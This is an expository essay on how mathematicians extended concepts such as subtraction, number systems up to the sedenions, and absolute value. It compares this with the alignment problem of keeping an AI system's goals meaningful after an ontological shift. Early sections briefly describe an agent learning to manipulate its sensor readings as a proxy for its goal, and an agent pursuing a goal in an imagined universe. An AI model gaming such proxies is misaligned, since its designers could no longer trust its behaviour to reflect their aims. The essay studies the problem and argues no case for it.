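# How mathematicians extended their concepts, and what this teaches about extending values to new domains

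## What it means to extend a concept, and why a machine's values may need it

Among the counting numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on), "take 5 from 3" has no answer. Most people now reply −2 without thinking, but the old meaning of "take away" didn't cover this case. Somebody had to decide what the phrase should mean here.

Mathematicians have made many decisions of this kind. For instance, they gave a meaning to 2 raised to the power ½, although nobody can multiply 2 by itself half a time. In each case they extended a concept from its original domain, the collection of things it applied to, to a larger one, and they had to choose which of its familiar properties to keep. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, face a question that looks similar. A system's goal refers to things in the system's picture of the world, and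 researchers need to decide what the goal should mean if that picture changes. The idea that the mathematical cases can help with this question is still being argued and is not an established theory.

### The extension problem

In the general problem, a function f gives an answer for everything in a domain D, and a larger domain E contains D. We also have a list of laws, which are general properties that f has throughout D. An *extension* of f is a function g on E that agrees with f on D, meaning that g(x) = f(x) whenever x is in D. The question is whether any extension obeys the listed laws on the whole of E and, if so, how many do.

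For subtraction, D is the collection of pairs of counting numbers (a, b) in which a is at least as large as b. E is the collection of all pairs of counting numbers, (3, 5) included. At least three laws hold on D:

- **The counting law:** a − b is a counting number.
- **The shift law:** adding 1 to both numbers changes nothing, so (a + 1) − (b + 1) = a − b.
- **The restoring law:** adding back what one took away returns the starting number, so (a − b) + b = a.

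No extension can keep both the counting law and the restoring law. Together they require 3 − 5 to be a counting number that gives 3 when added to 5, but a counting number plus 5 is at least 5.

Suppose instead that one keeps the counting law and the shift law but drops the restoring law. Then there are too many extensions. The shift law makes 3 − 5 equal to 4 − 6 and to 0 − 2, but it connects none of these to a pair in D, so their common value can be any counting number. Two of the possible rules are familiar. One makes 3 − 5 equal to 0, as when a baker with 3 loaves and orders for 5 ends the day with 0 loaves. Programmers use this rule for quantities that cannot fall below zero. The other makes 3 − 5 equal to 2, the distance between 3 and 5. Both rules obey the shift law everywhere.

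A mathematician who wants a single answer then needs a *tie-breaking condition*, a further requirement that selects one of the extensions the laws allow. One such condition is that taking away more never leaves more. Since 3 − 3 is 0, 3 − 5 must then be at most 0, and the only counting number that small is 0 itself, so this condition selects the baker's rule. Another is that the order of the two numbers does not matter, which selects the distance rule.

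We get the schoolroom answer by giving up the counting law. We admit new numbers but keep the restoring law and the ordinary laws of addition, including cancellation (if x + c = y + c, then x = y). Let x be 3 − 5. By the restoring law, x + 5 = 3, which is the same as (x + 2) + 3 = 0 + 3. Cancelling the 3s leaves x + 2 = 0. By cancellation again, any two numbers that satisfy this equation are equal. So 3 − 5 must be the one number that gives 0 when we add 2 to it, and we call that number "−2". This is a *forced extension*, meaning the only one compatible with the laws we chose to keep. Nothing in the old domain forced us to choose those laws.

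The same function can have no extension, exactly one, or many, depending on which laws the extension must keep.

An extension differs from an *analogue*, which obeys the old laws but may give different answers even on the old domain. Clock arithmetic is an analogue of ordinary arithmetic. It also has an answer to "take 5 from 3", since five hours before 3 o'clock is 10 o'clock. The restoring law holds there, since 10 + 5 is 3 on a clock, and so does cancellation. But 9 + 5 is 2 on a clock, while counting apples gives 14.

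Logicians have been less comfortable with extending concepts than mathematicians have. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, held that a proper definition must settle, for every object, whether the concept applies to it. On that view, a concept cannot be extended to new objects because its definition already covers every object, and what looks like expansion replaces one concept with another. The philosopher Meir Buzaglo, in *The Logic of Concept Expansion* (2002), proposed changing the logic so that concepts can expand. Buzaglo lists the square root, the power and the logarithm among the functions that mathematicians have expanded, and holds that they have expanded nearly every function "in a non-arbitrary way". Buzaglo's formal theory builds on forcing, where accepted laws leave only one possible value. Ternullo (2018) applied the theory to Georg Cantor's infinite numbers and found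 that Buzaglo's general account of mathematical knowledge fitted Cantor's thinking well, but that the formal logic might be unsuitable for justifying the infinite numbers by rigorous derivation.

### When the model of the world changes

A system that plans needs a model of its surroundings, and any model divides the world into kinds of things and their features. These make up the system's *ontology*. A chess program's ontology contains bishops and squares. A delivery robot's might contain doors, parcels and people.

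Suppose a system has the goal of keeping humans safe, and humans are basic objects in its ontology, as bishops are in the chess program's. The system then learns more physics and comes to model everything as quantum fields, quantities spread through all of space. It can still predict what will happen in the region where somebody is standing. But the new model has no entry for "human", and no state of the fields is labeled as safe or unsafe for one. Replacing one ontology with another is called an *ontological shift*, and here it leaves the system's goal undefined because the goal was stated in the old ontology.

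Peter de Blanc (2011) gave a more modest example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent that uses a classical model of physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which the model defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so it is no longer obvious how the agent should evaluate anything. A designer could avoid this problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since changing the model doesn't change the possible readings. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

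De Blanc treats a goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns each state of the model a number according to how desirable it is. This makes the resemblance to subtraction fairly exact when the new model contains all the old states and adds some. The utility function is then f, the old states are D, the new model is E, and the question is the extension problem stated above. The resemblance is weaker with quantum fields, because the new model does not contain the old states. Somebody must first say which new states correspond to which old ones, and de Blanc offered an algorithm for doing this. Subtraction needed no such step, because the pair (5, 3) is still the pair (5, 3) after the domain grows.

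An agent can keep pursuing a goal that no longer refers to anything in the real world. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a thought experiment. An agent with unlimited computing power has the goal of making diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. It can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it encounters evidence of quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the result to its camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation. The set-up is deliberately unrealistic, and this agent fails because it cannot change its ontology at all.

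Changes outside physics, even quite ordinary ones, can also break a concept. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for the breakdown of features or concepts when the world model changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and start another, so a patient's heart could stop without the other two following. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors moved to brain death, but that definition would also need revising if a technology could repair brains.

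Franklin and colleagues explain splintering by noting that a human concept refers to a bundle of correlated features, and that its label fits only while those features occur together. The same thing happens in machine learning. If every wolf in a set of training pictures stands on snow and every fox on grass, a classifier may learn to tell white backgrounds from green ones. "Wolf" and "white background" then give the same answers on the training pictures but different answers for a wolf in a meadow. The training pictures allow many extensions of the concept, and the classifier has learned one that nobody wanted.

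Franklin and colleagues hold that concepts with a mathematical formulation do not splinter. But the informal concept behind subtraction splintered, rather like the concept of death, which makes the history of mathematics relevant here. What remains of a stock, how far apart two numbers are, and what one must add to b to reach a are three different ideas. They agree on every pair in D, so nobody needed to separate them, but at 3 − 5 they give 0, 2 and −2. The formal definition stayed intact because it did not cover the new case.

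*Concept extrapolation* is the response to splintering. It extends the concept past the breakdown in a way that, as Franklin and colleagues put it, "preserves as much of its meaning as possible". The notes to AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) give as examples the concept of mass, for an AI that learns special relativity, and the concept of a hot dog, for an AI that meets an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. The episode also covers when extrapolation is possible and whether its result is unique, as a mathematician would ask about any extension. Extrapolating a concept on which a goal or value rests is called *value extrapolation*, or, in Armstrong's posts from 2026, value generalisation.

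### Why a goal cannot simply drop a concept

Scientists regularly abandon concepts and lose nothing by it. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, contrasts heat, which physicists refined, with vitalism, the doctrine that living things run on a special life force, which biologists discarded. The life force was only meant to help explain what organisms do, and chemistry explained that better. In the goal "avoid human suffering", however, the concept of suffering is used to rank outcomes. If a system deletes the concept because its new model predicts just as well without it, the goal no longer ranks any outcome above any other. The system therefore needs a new definition of suffering that applies in the new model.

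More data will not produce the successor either. Armstrong argues that with unlimited observation and computing, a system could find the right predictive concepts, but extending a value involves moral choices that do not follow from observation. In an example from Arbital's entry, someone who has only ever valued whole human minds learns that minds consist of parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they lack recursive language. Knowing all the facts about chimpanzee brains would still leave open whether chimpanzees count as persons in the sense that matters. Any redefinition of "person" in terms of the parts settles that question one way or the other.

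Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends a default rule that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should go on valuing it under the new description. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under the rule, they should still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. The entry concedes that a person who had erased all feeling for warmth would be equally consistent. Consistency alone therefore doesn't require people to follow the rule, and the argument for it appeals to what they already care about.

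People have also let some values fade, perhaps including honour, and they were not obviously wrong to do so. The need for a successor is best read as applying only if the designers want the goal to keep guiding the system. A person who stops caring about honour still has many other values to decide by, but a system with a single stated goal would have none left if that goal faded.

### How the two subjects met

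Most of the arguments on the AI side draw on physics and morals. De Blanc and Arbital reasoned from the transition to quantum physics. Armstrong, in the slides *"Generalised" models*, traces physics from Aristotle's elements through Newton's forces and relativity to quantum theory. He compares this with a moral example, a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist of the 1980s, whose loyalties were compatible only while Yugoslavia lasted.

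Sarah Constantin brought mathematical extension into the discussion with two short blog posts in July 2015. *What's a good ontology?* drew on de Blanc's paper and observed that changing one's ontology generally changes one's values. For example, nobody could want to explore other planets before learning that there were any. *Extension & Universality*, posted the next day, proposed that when a learner adds concepts to its ontology, the function that computes its values should extend to the larger ontology "while keeping the same values on the old nodes". This would be an extension in the strict sense, not merely an analogue. Constantin suspected a connection with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that certain functions can be extended from a smaller space to a larger one, but acknowledged that this could be entirely wrong and never stated the conjecture precisely.

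Little later work has taken the mathematics itself as a guide. Buzaglo and Ternullo wrote about the foundations of logic and mathematics, and Armstrong and colleagues have argued mostly from science, medicine and law. To find out whether the mathematical cases can help us think about values, we still have to start most of the comparison from the cases themselves.

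## Number: from counting to quaternions and octonions

The word "number" once covered only the results of counting. Mathematicians have since extended it to fractions, negative numbers, real numbers, complex numbers, quaternions and octonions. Each extension made new calculations possible, but the new system lacked some general property of the older numbers.

The laws that mathematicians most wanted to keep are equations, true whatever numbers the letters stand for:

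- **The commutative laws:** a + b = b + a and ab = ba.
- **The associative laws:** (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) and (ab)c = a(bc).
- **The distributive law:** a(b + c) = ab + ac.

### Fractions and negative numbers

To share 3 loaves among 4 people, we need a number x with 4x = 3. No whole number works, so we add a new number, ¾. The old laws then determine how to calculate with such numbers. For example, let s = ½ + ⅓. By the distributive law, 6s = 6 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ = 3 + 2 = 5, so s must be 5/6. A child who adds the tops and bottoms gets 2/5, but we could accept that answer only by giving up one of the old laws. In this sense, the addition of fractions is a forced extension.

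Two familiar facts about the positive whole numbers fail for fractions. Multiplying two positive whole numbers never gives a result smaller than either, but 6 × ½ is 3. Every collection of positive whole numbers has a least member, but the collection ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on has none. The second failure matters more to mathematicians, because many proofs about whole numbers begin by picking the smallest counterexample.

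Negative numbers take away more. Adding can now make a number smaller, and multiplying both sides of an inequality can reverse it: 2 is less than 3, but −2 is greater than −3. In return, every subtraction has an answer. The distributive law also settles the rule that puzzles schoolchildren, that a negative times a negative is positive. First, any number times 0 is 0, because x·0 = x·(0 + 0) = x·0 + x·0, and we can cancel one x·0 from each side. Then

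0 = (−1)·0 = (−1)(1 + (−1)) = (−1)·1 + (−1)(−1) = −1 + (−1)(−1).

By the distributive law, 0 = (−1)(1 + (−1)) = −1 + (−1)(−1). Adding 1 to both sides gives (−1)(−1) = 1. This argument doesn't depend on debts or temperatures. Someone could define (−1)(−1) as −1 instead, but then (−1)(1 + (−1)) would be 0 if they added first and −2 if they multiplied first.

People calculated with negative numbers for centuries before they were comfortable with them. In eighteenth-century England, Francis Maseres and William Frend argued that algebra should do without negative numbers, since nobody can take a greater quantity from a smaller one. Pogonowski (2019), in *Remarks on the Principle of Permanence of Forms*, lists John Playfair and Robert Woodhouse among those who replied to them. He also reports that until the early nineteenth century mathematicians treated negative numbers as useful tools but had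 reservations about accepting them fully.

Maseres and Frend were right that no counting number answers 3 − 5. George Peacock, a Cambridge mathematician, found a way to concede this and keep the negatives. His *Treatise on Algebra* (1830) divided the subject into "arithmetical algebra", where letters stand for positive whole numbers and a − b has a meaning only when b is smaller than a, and "symbolical algebra", where letters can stand for anything and, in Peacock's words, "the rules determine the meanings of the operations". Peacock could then say that −2 is whatever obeys the rules. Later mathematicians built the negative numbers out of pairs of counting numbers, so anybody who accepted the counting numbers had little reason to object. As far as I can see, nobody refuted Maseres and Frend on their own terms, but mathematicians stopped requiring a number to be a quantity of something.

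### The principle of permanence

Peacock still had to explain why symbolical algebra should use the rules of arithmetic rather than others. His explanation was the "principle of the permanence of equivalent forms", which had two halves in its 1830 version. The first half says that if two expressions are equal in symbolical algebra, they are equal whatever the symbols denote. The second says that, conversely, if someone discovers in arithmetic, or in another "subordinate science", that two expressions in general symbols are equal, they are equal in symbolical algebra too. Peacock's 1833 report to the British Association kept both halves but named only arithmetic as the source of the equalities, and in the 1840s he dropped the first half (Toader 2026, *Peacock's Principle as a Conservative Strategy*).

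The German mathematician Hermann Hankel restated the principle in 1867 as the permanence of formal laws. If two expressions in the general signs of arithmetic are equal, they should remain equal "when the signs cease to signify simple magnitudes" and the operations acquire a different content. Peacock had applied the principle to theorems as well as basic rules. Toader (2026), in *Hankel's principle as an anti-Kantian program*, takes the new name as a sign that Hankel restricted the principle to laws.

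The principle covers only equations. The rules that fail once numbers include fractions and negatives, such as "multiplication never makes a number smaller" and "every collection has a least member", are not equations, so their failure doesn't violate the principle.

Read literally, though, it is false even for equations. Leonhard Euler had already found a counterexample in the 1770s, the series

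(1 − aᵐ)/(1 − a) + (1 − aᵐ)(1 − aᵐ⁻¹)/(1 − a²) + (1 − aᵐ)(1 − aᵐ⁻¹)(1 − aᵐ⁻²)/(1 − a³) + …

When m is a positive whole number, the series sums to m. For m = 2, the first term is 1 + a, the second is 1 − a, and the rest are 0. An arithmetician would conclude that the series equals m in general. But for m = ½ and a = 4, its sum is about 0.376.

Peacock replied to Euler three times, in 1830, 1833 and 1845. In the last reply, he argued that the principle does not apply to the series because no recognised operation leads from m to it. This keeps the principle from failing, but someone must then judge which equations it applies to. In 1903, Bertrand Russell called the principle "simply a mistake", since one can easily describe operations that lack some of the properties of ordinary addition.

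Toader defends Peacock and Hankel by reading the principle of permanence as advice to keep the laws as far as possible, and to drop one only when the reasons for dropping it outweigh the reasons for keeping it. Hankel's writing provides good evidence for this reading, since he used the phrase "as far as possible" and warned readers not to assume commutativity unconditionally. The evidence in Peacock is weaker, because he tried hard to explain the exceptions away. Euler's series doesn't refute the principle if it is read as advice, but the principle then no longer determines what to do when two laws conflict.

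### Real and complex numbers

If a square has sides of length 1, the length of its diagonal squared is 2, but no fraction has a square of exactly 2. The real numbers fill such gaps. They obey all the laws listed above and keep the order of the fractions, but we can no longer write every number as one whole number over another.

The laws of arithmetic don't force the extension to the real numbers. Someone who only wants a square root of 2 could stop at the numbers a + b√2, with a and b fractions, without breaking any of those laws. Mathematicians settle the choice by also requiring that the numbers have no gaps, meaning that every nonempty collection with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Only the real numbers satisfy this condition together with the laws of arithmetic and order.

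Hankel thought that nobody could define the irrational numbers without geometry. He argued that an irrational number would require an infinite series of operations, which the mind cannot complete without contradiction. In 1872, five years after Hankel's book, Georg Cantor and Richard Dedekind each published a construction of the real numbers that started from the fractions. Their work showed that a definition without geometry was possible, though nobody had found one when Hankel wrote.

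The complex numbers come from adding a number i whose square is −1. Gerolamo Cardano calculated with such numbers as early as 1545, though, as Larvor, in *Syntactic analogies and impossible extensions*, notes, Cardano had no way of understanding them. Rafael Bombelli showed that the calculations led to no contradiction and still disliked them. William Rowan Hamilton, the Irish mathematician and astronomer, later removed the mystery by defining a complex number as a pair of real numbers, with the product

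(a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

The number i is then the pair (0, 1), and multiplying it by itself gives (−1, 0).

The commutative, associative and distributive laws still hold after this step, but the order is lost. An order compatible with arithmetic must meet two conditions: for every number x other than 0, exactly one of x and −x is positive, and sums and products of positive numbers are positive. By the first condition, either i or −i is positive. Both have the square −1, so by the second condition −1 is positive. But then (−1)(−1) = 1 is also positive, so 1 and −1 are both positive, which the first condition forbids.

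We can still order the complex numbers, for instance by comparing a first and then b, like words in a dictionary. But such an order isn't compatible with multiplication. Mathematicians therefore gave up asking which of two complex numbers is greater, and now compare their distances from zero.

Mathematicians could also add a second unit whose square is 1 instead of −1. Pogonowski describes the resulting "double numbers", which have a new unit e with e² = 1. They also obey the three kinds of law. However, (1 + e)(1 − e) = 1 − e² = 0, although neither factor is 0. Mathematicians call such factors zero divisors, and dividing by them in the usual way is impossible. Those who chose the complex numbers kept division but gave up order.

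Hankel also showed that the complex numbers cannot be extended to a larger system that obeys all three kinds of law, has no zero divisors and needs only finitely many units. Let x be any number in such a system. Because there are finitely many units, the powers 1, x, x², x³, … cannot all be independent, so x satisfies some polynomial equation with complex coefficients. Every polynomial splits into linear factors over the complex numbers, which gives (x − r₁)(x − r₂)…(x − rₙ) = 0 with each r complex. Since there are no zero divisors, one of the factors must be 0, so x is a complex number and the system is no larger than the complex numbers.

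### Hamilton's search for triplets

Complex numbers describe the plane, and multiplying by one of them turns and stretches it. Hamilton wanted triplets a + bi + cj, with i² = j² = −1, that would do the same for space. Van der Waerden (1976), in *Hamilton's Discovery of Quaternions*, identifies two requirements. Triplets should multiply out term by term, as the distributive law allows, and the length of a product should be the product of the lengths, where the length of a + bi + cj is √(a² + b² + c²). Hamilton called the second requirement the law of the moduli.

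Hamilton worked on the problem on and off for more than ten years. His *Letters describing the Discovery of Quaternions* recounts how, in October 1843, his sons asked him every morning at breakfast, "Well, Papa, can you multiply triplets?" He always answered that he could only add and subtract them.

The difficulty was what ij should equal. If multiplication is commutative, then (ij)² = i²j² = 1, which suggests that ij is 1 or −1. Since i + j has length √2, its square should have length 2. But (i + j)² = −2 + ij + ji, which is 0 if ij = 1 and −4 if ij = −1.

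The law of the moduli would hold in this case if ij + ji were 0. Hamilton's letter to John Graves of 17 October 1843, *On Quaternions; or on a new System of Imaginaries in Algebra*, describes how he tried ij = 0 and found it "odd and uncomfortable". It also breaks the law, because i and j both have length 1 and their product would have length 0. Hamilton then saw that ji = −ij would also make the sum 0, though it meant giving up commutativity. He wrote k for ij and left open for the moment whether k was 0.

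The product of two general triplets, a + bi + cj and x + yi + zj, is then

(ax − by − cz) + (ay + bx)i + (az + cx)j + (bz − cy)k.

If we add only the squares of the coefficients of 1, i and j, the total falls short of (a² + b² + c²)(x² + y² + z²) by (bz − cy)², which is the square of the coefficient of k. So the law of the moduli holds if k is a fourth unit, independent of 1, i and j, which adds a fourth dimension to the triplets.

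Van der Waerden draws attention to two words that Hamilton underlined in a notebook on the day of the discovery. The calculation had *forced* Hamilton not to neglect ij, and had *suggested* that ij might be a new unit. Only the first was a logical consequence of the laws. The second was an idea about how to satisfy them, and Hamilton still had to test it. With k² = −1, the multiplication rules are

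i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = −ji = k, jk = −kj = i, ki = −ik = j.

Hamilton checked whether the law of the moduli held for these new numbers, a + bi + cj + dk, and would have regarded "the whole speculation as a failure" if it had not. The law held, and he named the numbers quaternions.

A short argument from whole numbers shows why the triplets could not work. Both 3 (1 + 1 + 1) and 21 (1 + 4 + 16) are sums of three squares. If triplets met both of Hamilton's requirements, and the products of the units had whole-number coefficients, then multiplying 1 + i + j by 1 + 2i + 4j would give a triplet with whole-number coefficients whose squares add up to 3 × 21 = 63. But 63 is not a sum of three squares. It leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, while a square leaves 0, 1 or 4, and no three of these remainders add up to 7 or 15. *Sums of squares and normed algebras* uses this example against three-square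 identities in general.

The example doesn't exclude a rule with fractional or irrational coefficients. To exclude those too, suppose that ij = α + βi + γj for some real numbers α, β and γ, the form Hamilton first considered. Multiply both sides by i on the left. If multiplication is associative, the left side becomes i(ij) = (ii)j = −j. The right side becomes αi − β + γ(ij), and substituting for ij again gives j the coefficient γ². So γ² = −1, which is impossible for a real number γ.

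The loss of commutativity brought other losses. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions over the real or complex numbers, but x² = −1 has infinitely many among the quaternions, since bi + cj + dk is a solution whenever b² + c² + d² = 1. Hamilton recalled that even friendly people had "censured or ridiculed" these "monstrous innovations", but he insisted that the work was "at bottom quite conservative".

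### Octonions and sedenions

Graves admired the quaternions but had no clear view of how far mathematicians were "at liberty arbitrarily to create imaginaries". By December 1843 he had nevertheless created more imaginaries to form the octonions, which have eight units and still satisfy the law of the moduli. Arthur Cayley found them independently and published first, in 1845.

The octonions are not associative. *The Octonions* (Baez, 2001) gives a multiplication table for the units e₁ to e₇ in which (e₁e₂)e₃ = e₄e₃ = −e₆, but e₁(e₂e₃) = e₁e₅ = e₆. Octonions do satisfy a weaker law, that multiplication is associative in any calculation involving only two of them.

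Hamilton pointed out to Graves in July 1844 that octonion multiplication is not associative, and, according to Baez, invented the word "associative" at about this time. Mathematicians had always relied on the associative law, but they had little reason to name it while every multiplication they used obeyed it. This makes it difficult to list a concept's laws before extending it, because some of them may be hard to notice until a new case breaks them.

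Graves then tried sixteen units and "met with an unexpected hitch". The Cayley–Dickson construction is a general method that builds each system from pairs of numbers in the one before. It turns real numbers into complex numbers, complex numbers into quaternions, and quaternions into octonions. Applied once more, it gives the sixteen-dimensional sedenions, which have zero divisors.

| | Real | Complex | Quaternions | Octonions | Sedenions |
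|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Compatible order | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Commutative multiplication | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Associative multiplication | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| No zero divisors | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Zero divisors break the law of the moduli, because two numbers of positive length can now have a product of length 0. Yet every sedenion except 0 still has a reciprocal. In the earlier systems, having reciprocals went together with having no zero divisors, and Baez notes that the two properties are equivalent wherever multiplication is associative. The sedenions have only the first property, so whether we can still divide depends on which property we require for division.

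### Limits on what one can keep

Two theorems establish how far this kind of extension can go. Both concern *real algebras*, which are systems whose elements are combinations of units with real coefficients, and in which multiplication is distributive and real factors can move freely through a product.

Ferdinand Frobenius proved in 1878 that every finite-dimensional, associative real algebra without zero divisors is a copy of the real numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions. Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898, without assuming associativity, that every finite-dimensional real algebra with a 1 and a length satisfying the law of the moduli, |xy| = |x||y|, is a copy of one of these three or of the octonions.

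Frobenius's theorem is false without the condition "finitely many units". For example, the fractions whose tops and bottoms are polynomials in t, such as (t + 1)/(t² + 3), form a system that contains the real numbers but is not on Frobenius's list. Multiplication in this system is commutative and associative, and one can divide by anything except 0. According to *Division Algebras, Supersymmetry and Higher Gauge Theory* (2011), Urbanik and Wright showed in 1960 that Hurwitz's theorem does hold without the restriction to finitely many units.

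If we drop both associativity and the law of the moduli, and require only finitely many units and no zero divisors, we get other systems. Baez gets one by altering the quaternions slightly, so that i² is −1 plus a small multiple of j. But Kervaire and, independently, Bott and Milnor proved in 1958 that the number of units must still be 1, 2, 4 or 8. So Hamilton could not have found a satisfactory multiplication of triplets even if he had also given up associativity and the law of the moduli.

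None of these theorems determines which law to give up, and Hamilton had a real choice. Toader recounts that Hamilton had rejected constructions from 1831 and 1835 because they violated the distributive law, and that Charles Graves, John's brother, proposed a multiplication of triplets that was commutative but not distributive. Hankel mentioned a similar system by Hermann Scheffler and had no objection to it in principle. Hamilton kept the distributive and associative laws because the more advanced applications needed both.

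Another reason to give up commutativity comes from geometry. If you turn a book a quarter-turn about one axis and then about another, it generally ends up in a different position than if you make the turns in the opposite order. A commutative multiplication could not represent this, so someone who wants to calculate with rotations in space is giving up a law that never held for rotations.

The German mathematician Hermann Schubert drew the opposite conclusion. In 1894 he agreed that quaternions were valuable in geometry and mechanics, but denied that they were numbers, because the rules of arithmetic do not apply to them unconditionally. His version of the permanence principle allowed no exceptions. Giuseppe Peano objected that new rules need only preserve the old ones as much as possible. Schubert and Hamilton would have agreed about every calculation with quaternions, but they disagreed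 about whether a concept that has lost one of its laws is still the same concept. I don't think any theorem could settle that.

In practice, usefulness mattered more than the name. The product of two quaternions of the form bi + cj + dk has a real part and an imaginary part. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs treated these as two separate operations. Students now learn the real part, with its sign reversed, as the dot product of vectors, and the imaginary part as the cross product. After a bitter quarrel, most physicists adopted Gibbs's vectors and dropped quaternions. Yet the cross product keeps fewer laws than quaternion multiplication. It is neither commutative nor associative, and the cross product of any vector with itself is 0.

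## Absolute value: one idea with several successors

Hamilton tested his new numbers against the law of the moduli, which is a law about size. Mathematicians have extended the concept of size too, and in several directions at once. On the real line, the size of a number is its absolute value, |x|, which is x itself if x is positive or zero and −x if x is negative. So |3| and |−3| are both 3. It obeys at least four laws:

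- **The zero law:** |0| = 0, and every other number has a positive absolute value.
- **The product law:** |xy| = |x||y|.
- **The triangle inequality:** |x + y| is at most |x| + |y|.
- **Homogeneity:** stretching something by an ordinary number c multiplies its size by |c|.

On the real line, homogeneity is the same as the product law, because stretching x by c means multiplying x by c. In larger domains, one can hold without the other.

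### Complex numbers

The modulus of a complex number a + bi is √(a² + b²), its distance from 0 in the plane. For example, the modulus of 3 + 4i is 5. The modulus obeys all four laws and is a forced extension.

To see why, suppose another size ‖z‖ for complex numbers obeys the laws and agrees with |x| on the real numbers. Since i⁴ = 1, the product law gives ‖i‖⁴ = 1, so ‖i‖ = 1. Let u = c + si be any number at distance 1 from 0. Both c and s lie between −1 and 1, so the triangle inequality gives ‖u‖ ≤ |c| + |s| ≤ 2. Every power of u is also at distance 1 from 0, so ‖u‖ⁿ ≤ 2 for every n. If ‖u‖ were greater than 1, its powers would eventually exceed 2, so ‖u‖ is at most 1. The same argument applies to 1/u, so ‖u‖ is exactly 1. Every complex number other than 0 is such a u multiplied by its distance from 0, so its size must be that distance.

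We can identify a real number from its size and sign. This familiar fact, which was not on the list, fails for complex numbers, because a whole circle of them has size 1.

### Size as divisibility

Number theorists often need to know how many times a prime divides a number, and the ordinary absolute value doesn't help with this. For example, 50 and 51 are almost the same size, but 5 divides 50 twice and doesn't divide 51 at all.

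Kurt Hensel, a number theorist at Marburg, worked with a different kind of size. For a prime p, we can write any fraction x other than 0 as pᵐ × a/b, where p divides neither a nor b. The *p-adic absolute value* of x, written |x|ₚ, is p⁻ᵐ, and |0|ₚ is 0. For example, |50|₅ = 1/25 because 50 = 5² × 2, |1/5|₅ = 5 because 1/5 = 5⁻¹, and |51|₅ = 1 because 5 doesn't divide 51.

The product law holds because exponents add when we multiply. The triangle inequality holds in a stronger form, in which a sum is never larger than its larger part, because any power of 5 that divides two whole numbers also divides their sum. Homogeneity in the sense above fails because multiplying a number by 5 makes it five times smaller.

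A new notion of size gives a new notion of closeness. The series 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + … grows without limit on the real line. The sum of its first n terms is (5ⁿ − 1)/4, which differs from −1/4 by 5ⁿ/4. The 5-adic size of this difference is 5⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so the series converges 5-adically to −1/4.

This is an analogue of the ordinary absolute value, not an extension of it. It keeps three of the four laws, but it changes the sizes of numbers whose absolute values were already settled. By this measure 50 is smaller than 1, and no whole number is larger than 1, however many 1s we add together.

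Roquette (2003), in *History of Valuation Theory*, explains that Hensel defined his p-adic numbers by series that do not converge in the usual sense, and that his contemporaries doubted whether such numbers existed. In 1912 the Hungarian mathematician Josef Kürschák set out to remove the doubt. He took the properties of a function that Hensel had already defined and made them axioms for a "valuation" of any field, which is a system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except 0. Khanduja (2016), in *Origin and Development of Valuation Theory*, gives the axioms in modern form as the zero law, the triangle inequality, the product law, and a condition that at least one element has a size other than 0 or 1. Kürschák himself stated the triangle inequality only for sums of the form 1 + a, which is enough because ‖a + b‖ = ‖a‖ × ‖1 + b/a‖.

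Kürschák then filled the gaps in the fractions by Cantor's method, which supplies a limit for every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Measuring closeness by the ordinary absolute value gives the real numbers, and measuring it by the 5-adic one gives the 5-adic numbers. These are quite unlike the real numbers. For instance, they include a square root of −1. The numbers 2² + 1 = 5, 7² + 1 = 50 and 57² + 1 = 3250 have 5-adic sizes 1/5, 1/25 and 1/125. The sequence 2, 7, 57, … can be continued in the same way, and it approaches a 5-adic number whose square is −1.

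Kürschák also gave a formula for extending a size from a field without gaps to the solutions of polynomial equations over that field. If the lowest-degree equation that a new number satisfies has degree n and leading coefficient 1, the number's size is the nth root of the size of the constant term. The number 3 + 4i satisfies x² − 6x + 25 = 0, so its size is √25 = 5, as before. Alexander Ostrowski, who had come from Kiev to study with Hensel, gave a simple proof that this is the only possible extension.

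The words "without gaps" matter because the fractions have gaps, and we can extend their ordinary absolute value to the numbers a + b√2, with a and b fractions, in two ways. The size of a + b√2 can be |a + b√2| or |a − b√2|. Both rules obey Kürschák's axioms and agree on every fraction, but 1 + √2 has size 2.41… under the first and 0.41… under the second.

### Ostrowski's theorem

The fractions have a p-adic absolute value for each prime p, in addition to the ordinary one. In a paper dated 1916 and published in 1918, Ostrowski proved that every valuation of the fractions is one of these or a power of one.

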